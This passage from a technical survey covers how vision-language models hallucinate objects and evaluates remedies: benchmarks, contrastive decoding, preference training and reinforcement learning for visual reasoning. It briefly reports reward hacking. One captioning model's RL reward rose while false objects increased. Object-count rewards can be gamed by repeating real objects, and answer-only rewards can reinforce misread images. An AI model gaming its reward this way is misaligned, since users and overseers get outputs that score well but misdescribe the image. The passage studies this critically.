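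### Measures

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced CHAIR, which compares the objects in a caption with those that people have annotated in the image. CHAIRi is the share of object mentions that are wrong, and CHAIRs is the share of captions with at least one wrong object. The caption above names four objects, one of them wrong, so its CHAIRi is 25%, and it counts as a hallucinated caption in CHAIRs.

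A model can lower both scores by naming fewer objects, so *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) also reports object recall, the share of the objects in the image that a description includes. The example caption includes three of five, for a recall of 60%. "A dog on a couch" has a perfect CHAIRi of 0% but a recall of only 40%.

Neither measure detects the wrong colour or the misplaced cup. CHAIR also usually covers only the 80 object categories of COCO, a standard collection of annotated photographs, and it counts an object again each time a caption repeats it. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) found that 14.4% of object mentions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, the open model used in most of these experiments, were wrong. Counting each object once per caption raised the figure to 26.4%.

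POPE replaces the description with yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a remote control in the image?" The right answer is "yes" for half of them. The other half ask about absent objects, which are chosen at random (random), from objects common in the dataset (popular), or from objects that often appear alongside those in the picture (adversarial). POPE is easy to score, but a model's accuracy can rise because it answers "yes" more or less often.

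AMBER combines descriptions with yes-or-no questions and covers objects, attributes and relations (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026, *CONCOR*). It scores descriptions with a version of CHAIR and with coverage, which corresponds to object recall. In Lee's test, LLaVA-1.5-7B had an AMBER CHAIR score of 7.5% and named 51.8% of the annotated objects.

### Language habits

The most common explanation for hallucination is that the language model's priors outweigh the evidence in the image. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested this by adding noise to images, including one of a black banana among other fruit. As the noise increased, the probability of "black" fell and the model came to favour "yellow" and "green". Because only the image changed, this is an intervention, and it shows that the model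 relies on its priors when the visual evidence is poor. It does not prove that those priors cause the errors on clear images.

Rohrbach and colleagues trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words. On clear pictures, captioning models that hallucinated more tended to make errors that the text-only model would also make, such as adding a fork to a plate of broccoli. This is a correlation, and poor vision could also produce it, because a model that extracts little information from the image has to guess from the text.

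Noise can also have the opposite effect, making a model answer "yes" less often. Yin, Si and Wang (2025) found in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* that, on POPE questions with random objects, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" 39% of the time with clear images and 28% with noisy ones. The model apparently tends to answer "no" when it cannot make out an object.

### Objects that occur together

Training data may also teach a model to expect certain objects together. Rohrbach and colleagues observed that a cat in the picture often went with a hallucinated laptop, and a dog with a hallucinated chair. Changing the question gives stronger evidence than these correlations. In Leng and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-1.5 correctly confirmed about 73% of present objects in all three POPE sets. Their precision and recall figures imply that it wrongly answered "yes" for 6% of absent objects in the random set, 9%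 in the popular set and 15% in the adversarial set. Some of the increase could come from visual similarity, since objects from the same kind of scene may also look more alike.

Rohrbach and colleagues also trained models on a split of COCO in which the object pairs in the test captions never appear together in the training captions. For TopDown, a captioning model with attention, the share of captions with a hallucinated object rose from 8.4% to 11.3%. The test images differed too, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of the unfamiliar pairs.

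### Lost visual detail

An image encoder can discard detail that the language model needs. Rohrbach and colleagues tested this by removing parts of TopDown one at a time. Replacing its attention mechanism with a simple average raised the share of hallucinated captions from 10.8% to 14.2%. When they also withheld the feature maps, which preserve where things are in the picture, the share rose to 25.7%. Losing spatial information therefore causes hallucination in this older type of model.

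Newer models can also fail to use information the encoder has delivered. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, trained simple classifiers on the internal signals of LLaVA-1.5-7B. From the eighth layer on, the classifiers could usually detect whether the object named in a POPE question was in the picture. Wrong "yes" answers became detectable only around layer 12. But a classifier's average accuracy does not show its accuracy on the few questions the model gets wrong. The experiment also did not test whether the model uses the signal. It covered only whole objects, so the encoder may still lose small print or fine texture.

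### Longer text and fading attention

Another proposed cause is that the model pays less attention to the image as its answer gets longer, and relies more on the text it has already written. In the captions that Rohrbach and colleagues studied, hallucinated objects appeared late, on average at the sixth word of nine. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because captions name the most obvious objects first.

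Two interventions show that earlier text affects later errors. When Rohrbach and colleagues prevented TopDown from writing a hallucinated word, the words that followed changed 47% of the time. Sometimes one hallucination had led to another, such as a hallucinated cat followed by a hallucinated chair. Chen and colleagues gave a model two openings to continue, one neutral and one with extra descriptive words but no extra objects. With the descriptive opening, the share of continuations with a hallucinated object rose from 20% to 32%, although the lengths were matched. The share of named objects that were wrong barely changed, from 23.7% to 24.1%, so the model may have named more objects without becoming less accurate about each one.

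Neither experiment changed the model's attention directly. A direct test would keep the text fixed and strengthen attention to the image late in the answer. Supplying the image features repeatedly does not always reduce hallucination. In one pair of Rohrbach and colleagues' older models, the version that received the image features at every word hallucinated in 25.7% of captions, compared with 23.6% for the version that received them only at the start.

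### Training captions and rewards

Training captions sometimes mention things the image doesn't show. Someone who captions a holiday photograph may name the hotel behind the camera, and a model trained on many such captions could learn to guess at details outside the image. Researchers can test this by removing these mentions and retraining an otherwise identical model.

Rohrbach and colleagues provide indirect evidence by changing the training objective but not the training captions. Using reinforcement learning to reward the TopDown captioning model for similarity to human captions raised its similarity score from 107.6 to 117.2, but also raised the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 8.4% to 13.6%. This is reward hacking, because the reward did not penalise false objects enough to stop them becoming more common.

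### Contrastive decoding as a remedy and a test

If language habits cause hallucinations, subtracting those habits from the model's predictions should reduce them. Leng and colleagues' visual contrastive decoding (VCD) runs the model on the image v and on a noisy copy v′. Before choosing each word w, it combines the two scores as

z_VCD(w) = (1 + α) · z(w | v) − α · z(w | v′)

where z is the score before conversion to a probability and α sets the strength. This is classifier-free guidance applied to words, with a scale of 1 + α. No training is necessary.

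Suppose a picture shows a knife beside a plate, and the model gives "fork" a score of 3.0 and "knife" 2.8. Adding noise to the picture lowers the scores to 2.9 and 1.5. At α = 1, "fork" gets 6.0 − 2.9 = 3.1 and "knife" gets 5.6 − 1.5 = 4.1, so the correct word now scores higher. The correction works because noise lowers the score for "knife" more than the score for "fork". If noise lowered the score for "fork" more, the subtraction would strengthen the error.

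Subtraction can also promote absurd words that score very low with the noisy picture. To prevent this, VCD applies a plausibility constraint, which turned out to be very important. It keeps only words whose original probability is at least β times that of the most probable word, usually with β = 0.1.

Other methods create the contrast differently. *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes M3ID, which removes the image, and IBD, which contrasts the ordinary model with a version that attends more strongly to the image. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) keeps the image and adds a misleading instruction.

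After the model's early layers, self-introspective decoding (SID) ranks the image tokens by how much attention they receive. A second pass continues with the full text but only a few of the lowest-ranked image tokens, so it has little useful visual evidence. SID then subtracts this pass's scores, as VCD does. The shortened pass takes less compute than the full second run that VCD needs. *ClearSight* (2025) names slower inference and less coherent text as VCD's two main drawbacks.

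The table shows Leng and colleagues' POPE results for LLaVA-1.5 on COCO images, first with ordinary random sampling and then with VCD. The last column is calculated from their precision and recall.

| Absent objects | Accuracy | "Yes" when the object is present | "Yes" when it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 83.3% → 87.7% | 72.8% → 83.3% | 6.2% → 7.8% |
| Popular | 81.9% → 85.4% | 72.8% → 83.3% | 9.1% → 12.5% |
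| Adversarial | 79.0% → 80.9% | 72.8% → 83.3% | 14.8% → 21.5% |

Accuracy rose in every set, but only because the model confirmed more of the objects that were present. Its rate of false "yes" answers, which are the hallucinations, also rose. In the same study, however, InstructBLIP's false "yes" rate on random objects fell from about 18% to 10%.

### More "yes" answers and less random sampling

Yin and colleagues explain that visual contrastive decoding (VCD) shifts answers towards "yes" because a noisy image makes the model favour "no", and VCD subtracts that tendency. This helps if the model says "yes" too rarely without VCD. On questions about random COCO objects, VCD raised the share of "yes" answers from 39.2% to 46.4% and accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On adversarial questions from the GQA dataset, the model already said "yes" 54% of the time, and VCD lowered its accuracy from 80.9%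 to 78.0%.

They then tried answering "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close, a rule with no connection to hallucination. It reached 89.6% on the random COCO questions, more than VCD did.

The plausibility constraint accounts for another part of the reported gains. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, the model gives the correct answer, "no", a probability of 91.2%, so random sampling would choose "yes" the other 8.8% of the time. With β = 0.1, a word needs a probability of at least 9.12% to remain, so the constraint removes "yes" and the model always answers correctly. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable word, has the same effect without any contrast.

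Bendre and colleagues found the same problem in free-form descriptions. The table shows the share of captions that mention a hallucinated object, measured on 500 COCO images with β = 0.1 where it applies.

| Decoding method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Sampling with the plausibility constraint only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
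| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding did best on all three models. VCD did worse than its plausibility constraint alone, so the subtraction made the captions less accurate. When Bendre and colleagues replaced VCD's correction with random noise on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share fell from 57.2% to 51.4%.

### Whether any contrast helps

VCD therefore fails as a causal test, but this does not rule out language habits as a cause, since the noisy image may be a poor way to isolate them. Bendre and colleagues examined yes-or-no questions from POPE that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered with "yes". On average, VCD's correction moved the wrong answers 3.3 points further towards "yes" and the right ones 3.6 points, so it hardly distinguished between them. SID's correction moved wrong answers 1.6 points and right ones 3.1. It contains some information about the picture, but it still pushes both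 kinds of answer towards "yes".

A multiple-choice question removes this problem, because a push that applies equally to every option cancels out. Chen and colleagues built such a test from 2,000 COCO images. In the main setting, each question listed one object from the picture and four absent ones. They measured how often each correction favoured the true object over the average absent one.

| Method on LLaVA-1.5-7B | Correction favours the true object | Accuracy, α = 1 | Accuracy, α = 3 |
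|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | – | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| VCD | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

AvisC, like SID, weakens the visual evidence inside the model instead of adding noise to the image. On POPE, it also raised the share of present objects that the model confirmed from 74.4% to 76.0%, while reducing false "yes" answers from 8.1% to 7.0%. Bendre and colleagues did not test AvisC, so their conclusion that contrastive decoding does not reduce hallucination is too broad. However, Chen and colleagues' accuracy test uses a single sampled answer, and choosing from five named objects is easier than deciding what to mention in a long description. ICD also helped much less consistently on other models. On the larger InstructBLIP, its correction favoured the true object in only 5.6% of questions.

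### Less informative descriptions

Some methods reduce hallucination by making the model name fewer objects. Lee isolates this effect by raising the score of the token that ends the answer, which makes LLaVA-1.5-7B stop earlier without improving its vision. By calculation from Lee's figures, CHAIRi falls from 14.4% to about 7.7% as object recall falls from 80.5% to about 68%. Lower hallucination rates in preference-trained checkpoints could also come from naming fewer objects. Lee also cites Fazli and colleagues, who found that recent decoding-time methods made output less informative, and Sandhu and colleagues, who found shorter captions and lower recall after changing a model's attention.

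*Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (Nam and Jeong, 2026) lists AMBER scores for OPERA, an attention-based method that penalises candidate texts when attention concentrates on a few earlier tokens. OPERA reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions with a hallucination from 36.8% to 27.7%, one of the better results for an attention-based method, while VCD raised it slightly to 37.9%. The comparison leaves out coverage, so OPERA's descriptions may have been more accurate or just less complete.

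Newer models hallucinate less than LLaVA-1.5, but they still hallucinate. In Bendre and colleagues' tests with greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B named an absent object in 23% and 29% of their detailed captions, respectively. Both are small open models from 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about the largest commercial models, whose internal scores outside researchers usually cannot inspect.

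## Preference-training experiments against hallucination

Unlike contrastive decoding, preference training changes the model's weights, usually by applying DPO to pairs of descriptions of the same picture. The loss is the same as for text-only models, with the image added to the input. Because the output is still text, the method doesn't need Diffusion-DPO's approximations. The methods differ mainly in where the two descriptions come from, especially the worse one.

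### Sources of the worse description

In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had annotators correct the false passages in a model's answers instead of ranking whole answers. Each pair consists of the original answer as the worse one and the corrected version as the better one. They collected 1,400 pairs from the model Muffin, with an average of 2.65 corrected passages per answer. Of the corrections, 41% concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

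The two versions are identical outside the corrections, so the loss can concentrate on the words that matter. RLHF-V replaces the log-probability of an answer with

(1/N) · [ sum of log p over unchanged tokens + γ · sum of log p over corrected tokens ]

where γ is greater than 1 and N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected ones. In an answer with 60 unchanged and 4 corrected tokens, γ = 5 would raise the corrected tokens' share of the weight from 6% to 25%.

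Human annotators found errors in 55.5% of the trained model's answers, compared with 74.7% of Muffin's. The corrections account for only part of this improvement, because the researchers also fine-tuned the model on human-labelled questions about images and stopped cropping the training images. Cropping can remove an object that the caption mentions.

Human correction is expensive, so other methods produce the errors or the corrections automatically. POVID has GPT-4V insert errors into correct descriptions. HA-DPO, from *Beyond Hallucinations* (2023), trains on hallucinated and hallucination-free answers written in a matching style, since a model could otherwise learn to prefer one style over another. It also adds an ordinary language-modelling loss to keep training stable. Accounts of HA-DPO's training data differ. Lee describes the worse answers as containing inserted hallucinations, while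 Nam and Jeong group HA-DPO with methods that correct a model's own answers.

A third source is the model itself. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, build their pairs in four steps:

1. The model answers the same request several times with different random seeds, so that the answers share a style.
2. A language model splits each answer into separate claims and turns them into yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the clock read around 11:20?"
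3. An open VLM answers the questions. The score of an answer is minus the number of claims that this judge rejects.
4. Higher- and lower-scoring answers form pairs for DPO, and the trained model writes the answers for the next round.

People agreed with 96.7% of the pairs built this way, but with only 66.7% when the judge assessed whole answers. A weakness of the score is that it subtracts points for false claims and gives none for true ones, so an answer that makes fewer claims risks losing fewer points. Yu and colleagues balance the pairs by length in words, but this does not balance the number of objects the answers name.

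*Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models* (2024) introduces CSR, a method that relies mostly on the model's own scores. The language model scores each sentence as it writes, and CSR corrects that score using a measure of how well the sentence matches the image. The answers with the highest and lowest total scores form a preference pair.

CHAIR-DPO uses an object detector to judge answers. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025) sample two answers, compare the objects in each with the detector's list, and prefer the answer with the lower CHAIRi, the share of object mentions that are wrong. After discarding ties, they had 70,000 pairs for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Their reward is nearly the same as the measure they test on, and a model can improve its score without becoming more truthful. A description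 that mentions a dog, a couch and a non-existent remote control has a CHAIRi of 33%. If it mentions the dog twice more, its CHAIRi falls to 20%, even though the remote control is still there.

Preference training seems to reduce hallucination much more when a model trains on its own answers. DPO can only shift probability between the answers in its pairs, so a model that would never have written either answer may learn little about its usual errors. Nam and Jeong tested this with their method ViPSy, which gives the model a list of objects that a judge has confirmed in the picture, has it write eight descriptions, and trains it on the best and worst. LLaVA-1.5-7B's average score on five hallucination measures (lower is better) fell from 25.2 to 3.7 after training on its own descriptions. It fell only to 11.2 with descriptions by the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B and to 15.6 with descriptions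 by GPT-5 mini, although the object lists were the same.

### Training that ignores the picture

Preference pairs can teach a model which words to avoid without teaching it to check the image. If many of the worse descriptions mention a remote control, training may make "remote control" less likely for every picture. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *mDPO* by training the small model Bunny-v1.0-3B on 10,000 pairs with and without their images. On MMHalBench, a set of questions about pictures, the model trained without images did as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better. Plain DPO had raised the base model's score only from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6, so the images added nothing to a small gain, though this one result does not show that DPO always ignores images.

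Their method, mDPO, adds a second comparison in which only the image changes:

−log σ( β log [ p_θ(y_w|m, q) / p_ref(y_w|m, q) ] − β log [ p_θ(y_w|m⁻, q) / p_ref(y_w|m⁻, q) ] )

Here m is the image, q the request, y_w the better description and m⁻ a random crop covering less than 20% of the image. If training made the description more likely by the same factor with the full image and with the crop, the two terms would cancel and the loss would stay at its starting value, so only a change that depends on the image can reduce it. A third loss, the anchor, penalises any fall in the better description's probability below the reference model's. Plain DPO allows such a fall as long as the worse description's probability falls by a larger factor, as in the example for Diffusion-DPO.

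Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, argue that mDPO's image comparison does not follow from DPO's derivation. The extra term in DPO's reward cancels only when both answers share an image and a request, but mDPO leaves it out even when the images differ.

The symmetric version, SymMPO, pairs the image m with a similar image m′ that has its own correct description y′. Training teaches the model to rank y above y′ for m, and y′ above y for m′. Each comparison now uses a single image, so the extra term cancels. The design also rules out learning from the text alone. If a model favours y over y′ by a margin d regardless of the image, the combined loss is −log σ(d) − log σ(−d). This is lowest at d = 0, so any such preference increases the loss.

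In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Entity-Centric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025) make the image comparison more specific. They use an image editor to remove or replace some of the objects that the text mentions, and treat the edited picture as the worse image. They make similar edits to the request and give extra weight to the words for the affected objects. They report 85.9% less hallucination on Object HalBench, a test of detailed descriptions of COCO photographs. But RLAIF-V, which does not contrast images, achieves an 84% reduction in the same comparison (8.5%, against 52.3% for LLaVA-1.5-7B without preference training), so the 85.9% figure is little evidence that the edited images help.

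The table shows scores before and after training. The third column is the share of descriptions on Object HalBench that mention an object that isn't in the image. The last column is coverage, the share of annotated objects on AMBER that the descriptions name. The figures come from each method's own paper, except for RLAIF-V's coverage, which Lee measured.

| Method | Base model | Descriptions with a false object | Object coverage |
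|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF-V | Muffin | 50.5% → 12.2% | – |
| RLAIF-V | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.5% → 10.5% | 51.8% → 50.0% |
| CHAIR-DPO, β = 0.2 | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 47.4% → 8.6% | 51.7% → 46.6% |
| Plain DPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.7% → 49.0% | 51.8% → 55.1% |
| mDPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.7% → 35.7% | 51.8% → 52.4% |
| Plain DPO | Bunny-v1.0-3B | 43.0% → 44.3% | 75.6% → 74.1% |
| mDPO | Bunny-v1.0-3B | 43.0% → 27.0% | 75.6% → 67.4% |

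Trained on the same preference pairs, mDPO reduced hallucination much more than plain DPO. Coverage did not fall below the base model's on LLaVA-1.5-7B, but it fell eight points on Bunny. CHAIR-DPO also shows a trade-off between hallucination and coverage. When Compagnoni and colleagues weakened its KL penalty by lowering β from 0.5 to 0.2, the hallucination score on AMBER improved from 3.8% to 3.0%, but coverage fell from 48.7% to 46.6%.

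### Comparing models at equal recall

Lee asked how much of the improvement comes from naming fewer objects. He used two separate sets of 500 COCO photographs to test four public checkpoints of LLaVA-1.5-7B, trained with RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO, CSR and HA-DPO. On the first set, object recall fell from 80.5% for the base model to between 65.1% and 76.2% for the four checkpoints.

For a fair comparison, the base model should name equally few objects, so Lee makes it stop earlier by adding a constant b to the score of its end token. Suppose that after two sentences this token has a log-probability of −3.5 and the most likely other token −0.5. Any b of 3 or more ends the description there. With greedy decoding, a smaller b leaves the text up to that point unchanged, so one ordinary description is enough to work out the result for every positive b. Plotting the hallucination rate against recall for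 all these values of b produces the stopping curve.

The base model matches RLAIF-V's recall when it is stopped after about 52 words. Early stopping reproduces 6.7 points (61%) of RLAIF-V's 11.0-point improvement in CHAIRi, and the other 4.3 points remain at equal recall. Lee chose the cutoff, b, on one half of the images and compared the models on the other half, so that the match did not depend on chance features of the test images.

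In the table, CHAIRi and recall are for the first set of photographs, and the other columns give both sets.

| Checkpoint | CHAIRi | Object recall | Total gain, points | Gain at equal recall, points | Share reproduced by stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14.4% | 80.5% | – | – | – |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 11.0 and 11.9 | 4.3 and 5.0 | 61% and 58% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 10.5 and 11.8 | 2.4 and 4.6 | 77% and 61% |
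| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 8.9 and 9.6 | 1.3 and 2.5 | 86% and 74% |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 2.3 and 4.2 | −1.5 and 1.1 | Too uncertain |

HA-DPO's remaining gain is indistinguishable from zero on both sets, and CSR's is narrowly so on the first. None of the four checkpoints significantly improved F1, which combines precision and recall over distinct objects. On AMBER, stopping reproduced all of CSR's gain but only 20% of the gain from RLAIF-V, which lost little coverage there.

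The trained models do not stop early. RLAIF-V's descriptions average 93 words, slightly more than the base model's 90, but name 2.2 kinds of object instead of 3.2. Matching the models by length would therefore have missed most of the effect. When Lee made RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR write for longer, they recovered only 2% to 9% of the lost recall, and at least 94% of the added object mentions repeated objects the description had already named.

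Lee also tested what the models had learned by measuring how training changed the probability of each object word in the base model's descriptions, first with the right image and then with an unrelated one. RLAIF-V reduced the probability of false objects about 67 times more than that of real ones with the right image, but only about 2.3 times more with the unrelated one, so it had learned to use the image. For CHAIR-DPO, the factor was about 1.7 with either image. Its training seems to have taught it which words are often wrong, which is the problem that Wang and colleagues describe.

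### Restoring the missing objects

The base model's description of the same picture still names about half of the objects that RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR miss. Lee's proposed repair generates descriptions from both the base model and the preference-trained model, then looks for objects that only the base model names. If the base model gave the object's first token a high enough probability, the repair adds a sentence such as "There is also a handbag in the image." It requires no training, but it needs a second description for every picture.

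On the second set of photographs, with a threshold fixed in advance, the repair raised recall to within one point of the base model's 80.1% for all three checkpoints, but they lost most of their gain in precision. The share of distinct objects that were false rose from 8.4% to 21.6% for RLAIF-V and from 7.6% to 25.0% for CHAIR-DPO, compared with 26.9% for the base model. Between 55% and 59% of the objects the repair added were not in the picture. For a parking lot, it correctly added a truck, but also a car and a fire hydrant that were not there. At almost full recall, only the repaired RLAIF-V clearly beat a base model that stopped slightly early. The repair shows that the base model retains useful information, but a practical version would have to check each object against the image.

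### Claims that survive, and newer base models

Preference training reduces the number of false objects in descriptions, and for three of the four checkpoints part of the reduction remains when models are compared at equal recall. The evidence no longer supports attributing the whole fall in CHAIRi to better use of the image. Ranking methods by raw hallucination rate is also unreliable. RLAIF-V and CHAIR-DPO have almost the same CHAIRi, but RLAIF-V keeps a significantly larger reduction at equal recall.

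Some results are harder to explain as models leaving things out. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, mDPO reduced hallucination while preserving coverage. RLHF-V's answers contained fewer errors of all kinds, yet GPT-4 rated them as more informative than Muffin's. Lee tested neither method, and his analysis does not cover wrong colours, numbers or positions.

RLAIF-V also has side effects that a test of descriptions would not reveal. Lee found that it was 3.4 to 5.6 points less accurate than the base model on POPE's yes-or-no questions, because it answers "yes" less often. In Nam and Jeong's tests, its accuracy on CV-Bench, a benchmark of visual skills, fell from 61.9% before training to 42.4% after.

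Almost all of these figures come from LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small model from 2023 that makes many obvious errors. ViPSy cut the average hallucination score by 85% on that model, but when Nam and Jeong applied it to newer models, the score fell by only 14% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B (from 9.5 to 8.2) and 22% on InternVL3.5-8B (from 8.7 to 6.8). Newer models have fewer easy errors to remove, and a judge may miss more of the errors that are left. The averages also leave out coverage, so even these smaller gains could partly come from descriptions that mention fewer objects.

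Compagnoni and colleagues note that developers' own preference training is usually the last stage of training and often rewards answers that fulfil the request, whether or not they are true to the picture. A current model could therefore hallucinate and omit objects at different rates from LLaVA-1.5. Researchers can measure this on any open model, because the stopping curve requires only one description per image and its token probabilities.

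## Reinforcement learning for visual reasoning and for models that also generate images

Many questions about images have one right answer, such as the size of an angle or the height of a bar in a chart. A program can check these answers without a reward model or preference pairs. Developers therefore train vision-language models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method already used to train text models to work through mathematics problems.

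### Rewarding the final answer

The model receives an image and a question, writes out its reasoning and then gives a final answer. The program checks only the answer. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, use the reward

r = ½ · [answer correct] + ½ · [answer in the required format]

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. They sample five responses per question and apply GRPO. If all five follow the format and two are correct, the rewards are 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the advantages are about 1.22 for the correct responses and −0.82 for the others. Every word of a correct response gets the same 1.22, including any sentence that misdescribes the picture.

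Sarch, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe a large open experiment of this kind in *Vero*. They selected 59 datasets from more than 250 candidates and took 100,000 examples for each of six categories: charts and text in images, science and mathematics, spatial tasks, general knowledge, locating and counting objects, and captioning. The reward function depends on the type of answer, since checking a bounding box requires a different method from checking a number.

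The training raised the average scores of five already post-trained models by 2.9 to 5.4 points across 30 benchmarks. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, rose from 71.5 to 74.4. The base version of this model, which had only been pretrained, gained 12.9 points and reached 73.0, above the score of the developer's post-trained version before this training. Training on a single category did not transfer reliably to the others, so the breadth of the data seems to matter a great deal.

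### Learning without the picture

A higher benchmark score does not prove that a model has become better at reading images. Ye and colleagues trained four versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, varying only what accompanied each question. They then tested each version with the real diagrams. The base model scored 17.5% on this test.

| Shown with each question in training | Gain with real test images | Share of the full gain |
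|---|---|---|
| The real diagram | 23.8 points | 100% |
| A text description of the diagram | 17.1 points | 72% |
| Nothing | 13.7 points | 57% |
| A plain grey image | 12.5 points | 52% |

Much of the improvement did not come from practice with images, since training the larger 7B model on grey images recovered 78% of the gain. About half of the 3B model's gain also remained on questions for which the base model already gave a readable answer, so better formatting does not explain this result. The trained models do use the diagrams, because none gained more than five points when Ye and colleagues removed the diagrams from the test.

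A second test used pairs of coordinate plots that differ in one fact and required the model to answer correctly for both. Training with real diagrams improved the 3B model's accuracy by 14.3 points when an arrow marked the point to read, but by a negligible 1.8 points when the model had to find a named point itself. With longer training, in which the image encoder was also trained, accuracy at finding named points fell from 45.5% to about 41% after 400 steps, while accuracy on Geometry3K was around 44%. The 7B model, however, gained 3.5 points at finding named points after ordinary training with real images.

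Ye and colleagues then changed the training questions but kept the same reward. Each new question identifies a point only by a relation, such as "the point with the smallest y-coordinate", so the model has to find the point before it can read its position. On plots with 20 points, more than in any training plot, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. After 30 training steps, accuracy had reached 74% with real plots but had barely improved with grey images. Adding a caption that gave away the answer cut the gain by nearly two thirds. These results are strong evidence that the training questions determine whether the model learns to use the image, although coordinate plots are much simpler than photographs.

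### Cropping and zooming

Small details can disappear when an encoder divides a large image into patches, so some models can inspect part of the image again while they reason. The model writes the coordinates of a region, software crops and enlarges it, and the crop enters the sequence as new image tokens. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) credits OpenAI's o3 with popularising this approach and lists DeepEyes, Pixel-Reasoner and Mini-o3 among the open models that learn it by reinforcement learning. Other models, such as Thyme, write code to process the image.

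Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, tested each stage of training both with and without the cropping tool. This splits the gain into two parts:

gain with the tool = gain without the tool + change in the tool's benefit

Suppose training raises accuracy from 58% to 72% with the tool and from 60% to 70% without it. The tool's benefit goes from −2 to +2 points, so it accounts for 4 of the 14 points gained. In tests of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B on six benchmarks, most of the improvement came from better performance without the tool. Training also reduced the errors that the tool caused, but it did little to help the models use the tool to correct answers they got wrong without it.

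*Thinking Once Is Enough* (2026) cites a similar result for DeepEyes, where training without the extra crops already produced strong gains. *Tool-to-Self* (2026) therefore trains a model to work without the tool, which reduces the computation needed for each answer. A visible crop can still help a user check an answer if the answer actually depends on the crop.

### Longer reasoning and hallucination

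Step-by-step reasoning helps with some visual tasks and hurts performance on others. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu et al., 2026) compared direct answers with written reasoning in 14 models that had no special reasoning training. On average, reasoning raised scores by 6.1% in mathematics, 4.9% on tasks with several images and 2.9% in science. It lowered them by 4.8% in counting, 4.6% in locating objects and 3.3% on knowledge questions about images.

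Models trained to reason also seem to hallucinate more. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, compared eight of them with the Qwen2.5-VL models they started from, and all eight did worse on five tests of perception. Models trained only by reinforcement learning declined less than those that first learned from written examples of reasoning. To test the effect of length, the researchers shifted the models' internal signals to make the reasoning longer or shorter. Accuracy rose and then fell as the reasoning grew longer, and it peaked at shorter lengths on hallucination tests than on mathematics tests. Removing the reasoning altogether also lowered accuracy, so skipping it does not simply restore the model's behaviour from before it was trained to reason.

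The usual explanation is that models attend less to the image as their reasoning goes on. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) reports that attention to image tokens peaks within the first few tens of generated tokens and then falls steadily, while attention to the model's own text keeps rising. Jin and colleagues found that phrases such as "Let me double-check the image" became correspondingly rarer as the reasoning continued. When they obscured essential parts of the pictures, the models wrote more of these phrases but still seldom declined to answer.

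Falling attention to the image is weak evidence by itself, because attention weights sum to 1 and the text keeps getting longer. If a model spread its attention evenly over 576 image tokens and its own output, the image's share would fall from 92% after 50 generated tokens to 22% after 2,000.

The effect of reinforcement learning on attention also depends on the comparison. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, found that reinforcement learning increased attention from the reasoning to the image in the middle and late layers. They compared each model with the same model after supervised training on examples of reasoning, whereas Liu and colleagues compared it with the original model. Both results can hold if the supervised stage reduces attention and reinforcement learning partly restores it. Li and colleagues also counted the questions that a model answered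 correctly with the picture but incorrectly with a black image. This number did not rise steadily over the stages of training, so more attention did not reliably mean better vision.

### Right answers from wrong readings

Rewarding only the answer can reinforce a false description of the picture. In a four-option question, a model that misreads the diagram and then guesses is right a quarter of the time, and when it is, GRPO reinforces the misreading along with the guess. *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) describes this as a source of plausible reasoning built on flawed visual understanding.

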